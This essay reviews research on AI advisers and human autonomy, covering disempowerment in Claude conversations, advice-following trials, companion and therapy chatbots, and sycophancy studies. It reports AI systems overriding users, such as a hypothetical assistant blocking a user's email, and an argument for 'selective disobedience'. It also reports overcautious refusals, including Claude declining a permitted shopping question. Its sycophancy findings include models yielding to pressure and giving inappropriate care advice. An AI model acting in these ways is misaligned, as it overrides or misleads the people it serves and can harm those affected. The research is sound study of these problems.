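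*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI teammates should learn to "selectively override commands" when this better serves people's long-term wellbeing. As a warning, it also discusses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which endangers its crew after a conflict between keeping the mission secret and obeying orders.

Refusing an order is usually less drastic than acting against it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates a robot that receives orders of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse, ask a question or suggest something safer. Training methods designed for safety made robots less likely to obey dangerous orders, but more likely to be too cautious. In a separate study, people read about situations such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate heavier than its limit. They trusted the robot most when it refused and offered an alternative,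 such as fetching a trolley. They were rating imagined robots, though, and might be less patient with a real one.

The supervisor can still move the crate himself. If Ruth's assistant refuses to send her letter and tells her so, she can send it from her phone. But if the assistant also controls her email account and blocks the message there, it has overridden her.

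## What happens when people rely on an AI's judgement?

People can let an AI run much of their lives by handing it their decisions, without it ever overriding them. The case for letting a wiser AI guide people depends on the assumption that those who follow it will live better by their own standards. Nobody can test this with a superhuman adviser yet, but researchers have begun to measure what happens when people rely on current chatbots.

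### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering by itself, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be acting on her own values.

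A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds.

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | How it might look for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms false or doubtful beliefs | It agrees that her manager is plotting against her |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | She asks whether her manager is a bad person and adopts the answer |
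| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | She sends a resignation letter it wrote, word for word |

A small Claude model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though on a four-level scale that still allows considerable disagreement.

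Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A rate this low is hard to measure well. If the larger model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, false alarms would make up about two thirds of these cases. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

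The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done, typically sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who regret following advice may never go back to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher.

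The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings once they notice that something has gone wrong, and those who have adopted a false belief usually haven't noticed.

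This method can't show whether Claude made anyone's life worse. The researchers saw single conversations from one company's users and couldn't know what those people would have done without Claude. Someone who sent a disastrous message that Claude wrote might otherwise have sent an equally disastrous one that a friend suggested.

### Taking an AI's advice

Experiments can provide the missing comparison. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions varied. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

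By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received some advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still followed the AI's advice.

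Their wellbeing did not benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing (by 0.09, interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be chance. In the advice groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to change something.

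The advice was probably not terrible. A filter caught potentially harmful replies, only 0.09% of the total, before anyone saw them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, including for effectiveness, though advice that experts rank highly can still leave the person who takes it no happier.

The trial's design limits what we can conclude from the lack of benefit. The comparison group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues can't tell how people would have fared with no chatbot, or with a sensible friend. Three weeks is also too short to judge the decisions that matter most. If Ruth had started her nursing course three weeks ago, she might well be exhausted and short of money even if going was the right decision.

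Using a chatbot repeatedly may also affect where people look for advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long personal survey. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The researchers also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the change over the week could have come from thinking about relationships every day.

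### Company and therapy

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

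Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialised slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. This result drew the most attention, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The two questions the team registered in advance, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about differences between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, not between heavy and light users.

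The same doubt applies to the longest study. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, but only 439 of them completed a second survey about a year later. In that second survey, people who were more engaged with the chatbots spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect through social contact is tiny, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average. Zhang and colleagues allowed for people's wellbeing at the start, but they measured later engagement, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

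Talking to a chatbot can ease loneliness over a few days. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session for a week. But loneliness also fell in the comparison group, and it was clearly lower among the chatbot's users on only four of the seven days.

The best results come from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained on expert-selected therapy dialogues. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes their 2025 trial (Heinz et al.) of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list.

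| Change in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 |

Clinicians consider a five-point drop meaningful. At four weeks, Therabot's advantage was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for worries about weight, both large effects by the usual rule of thumb.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% improvement in depression symptoms among users of the chatbot, Therabot, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. By eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as Therabot's users. The people on the waiting list also knew they hadn't been given Therabot, which can affect how people rate their own symptoms. Staff supervised the chatbot during the trial, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns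 and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, according to C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre.

Other therapy chatbots have done less well. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools earlier trials and finds a moderate benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations across ten studies) but none for anxiety across eight. Therapy still has the best evidence of any use of AI guidance, but it is an unusually easy case. Someone with depression and the people treating her agree on what counts as improvement, a questionnaire can measure it within weeks, and therapists had already worked out methods for the chatbot to copy. Ruth's choice between accounts and nursing has none of these advantages.

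### Telling people what they want to hear

An AI adviser can also fail by flattering people or agreeing with them more than it should, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer about half the time.

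In one experiment from a study of sycophantic AI, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the study's experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so some participants may have apologised later.

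Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none, and followed them for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

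An AI giving in to a user is worse when somebody else bears the consequences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) used 450 cases, taken from clinical guidelines and similar references, in which a person seeks advice for a child, an elderly parent or an animal. A language model played the caregiver for up to five rounds, sometimes asking neutral questions and sometimes pressing for a worse treatment.

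Claude Sonnet 5 gave appropriate advice at first in 88.7% of cases. Among those, it later gave inappropriate advice in 19% of neutral conversations and 70% of conversations where the caregiver wanted the worse option. In one case, it offered a parent acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up, while explaining why the baby didn't need it. Across the models tested, the caregiver's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points. Another model judged the conversations, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of them saw the same pattern.

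In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues also had the patient ask for the worse treatment herself. The models gave way about as much as when someone else asked for her. But the requests differ morally, because a woman may refuse treatment for herself on grounds that don't entitle her son to refuse it for her. Models that treated the requests alike were responding to whoever was typing, whether or not that was the patient. To respect people's right to run their own lives, an AI would have to work out whose treatment is being decided.

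Giving in is harder to define when the user is the only person affected. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) sent three commercial models short scripts in which an unhappy 30-year-old feels that people look down on her. She then asks which luxury item would impress them, where to meet someone famous, or how to change her body with diet pills and surgery. In 900 sessions, GPT 5.4 helped with these plans 91% of the time and Grok 4.1 99% of the time, usually after saying that the plans wouldn't solve the real problem. Claude 4.6 never helped, and asked about her feelings and friends instead.

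Lee counts the help as a failure, which is debatable. An adviser that says a handbag won't win anyone's respect and then recommends a handbag has been honest and left the decision to the buyer. Claude's refusal to discuss handbags at all looks more paternalistic. The diet pills are a stronger case for holding back. The study can't show which response leaves people better off, because it used three scripts, repeated a hundred times for each model, and no real users. Lee proposes a compromise, in which the model gives a supportive answer that includes one brief reminder of another way to see the problem.

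### From present chatbots to a wiser adviser

None of these trials tested an adviser that understood people better than they understand themselves. The models had also been trained partly on human approval, which rewards sycophancy. Developers commonly train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented requests that invited disempowering answers. Choosing its highest-scored answer from up to 32 candidates barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. The preference model did not actively favour such answers, but this part of training did little to remove the problem.

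The weak results for GPT-4o are poor evidence that a wiser adviser would fail, because an AI trained on how people's decisions turned out years later might give quite different advice. Therabot's designers aimed to help users recover, and its users did improve, which gives some reason for hope. But this is not evidence that an AI could choose people's goals for them.

The findings about users may stay true longer than those about models. Most people followed advice after one short conversation, whatever the stakes, and many preferred the adviser that agreed with them. Suppose 100 people ask an AI whether to leave their jobs, and 75 do as it says. An AI that is right nine times in ten will mislead seven or eight of them, while one that is right half the time will mislead 37 or 38. A wellbeing survey three weeks later might not detect the difference. Users could also leave a wise adviser for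 a flattering one before they had time to see that the wise one was right.

A fairer test would randomly give people facing a real decision advice from an AI, advice from a skilled human, or no advice. They would write down beforehand what they wanted from the next few years, and researchers would later find out who got it, though by then the AI tested would be long out of date.
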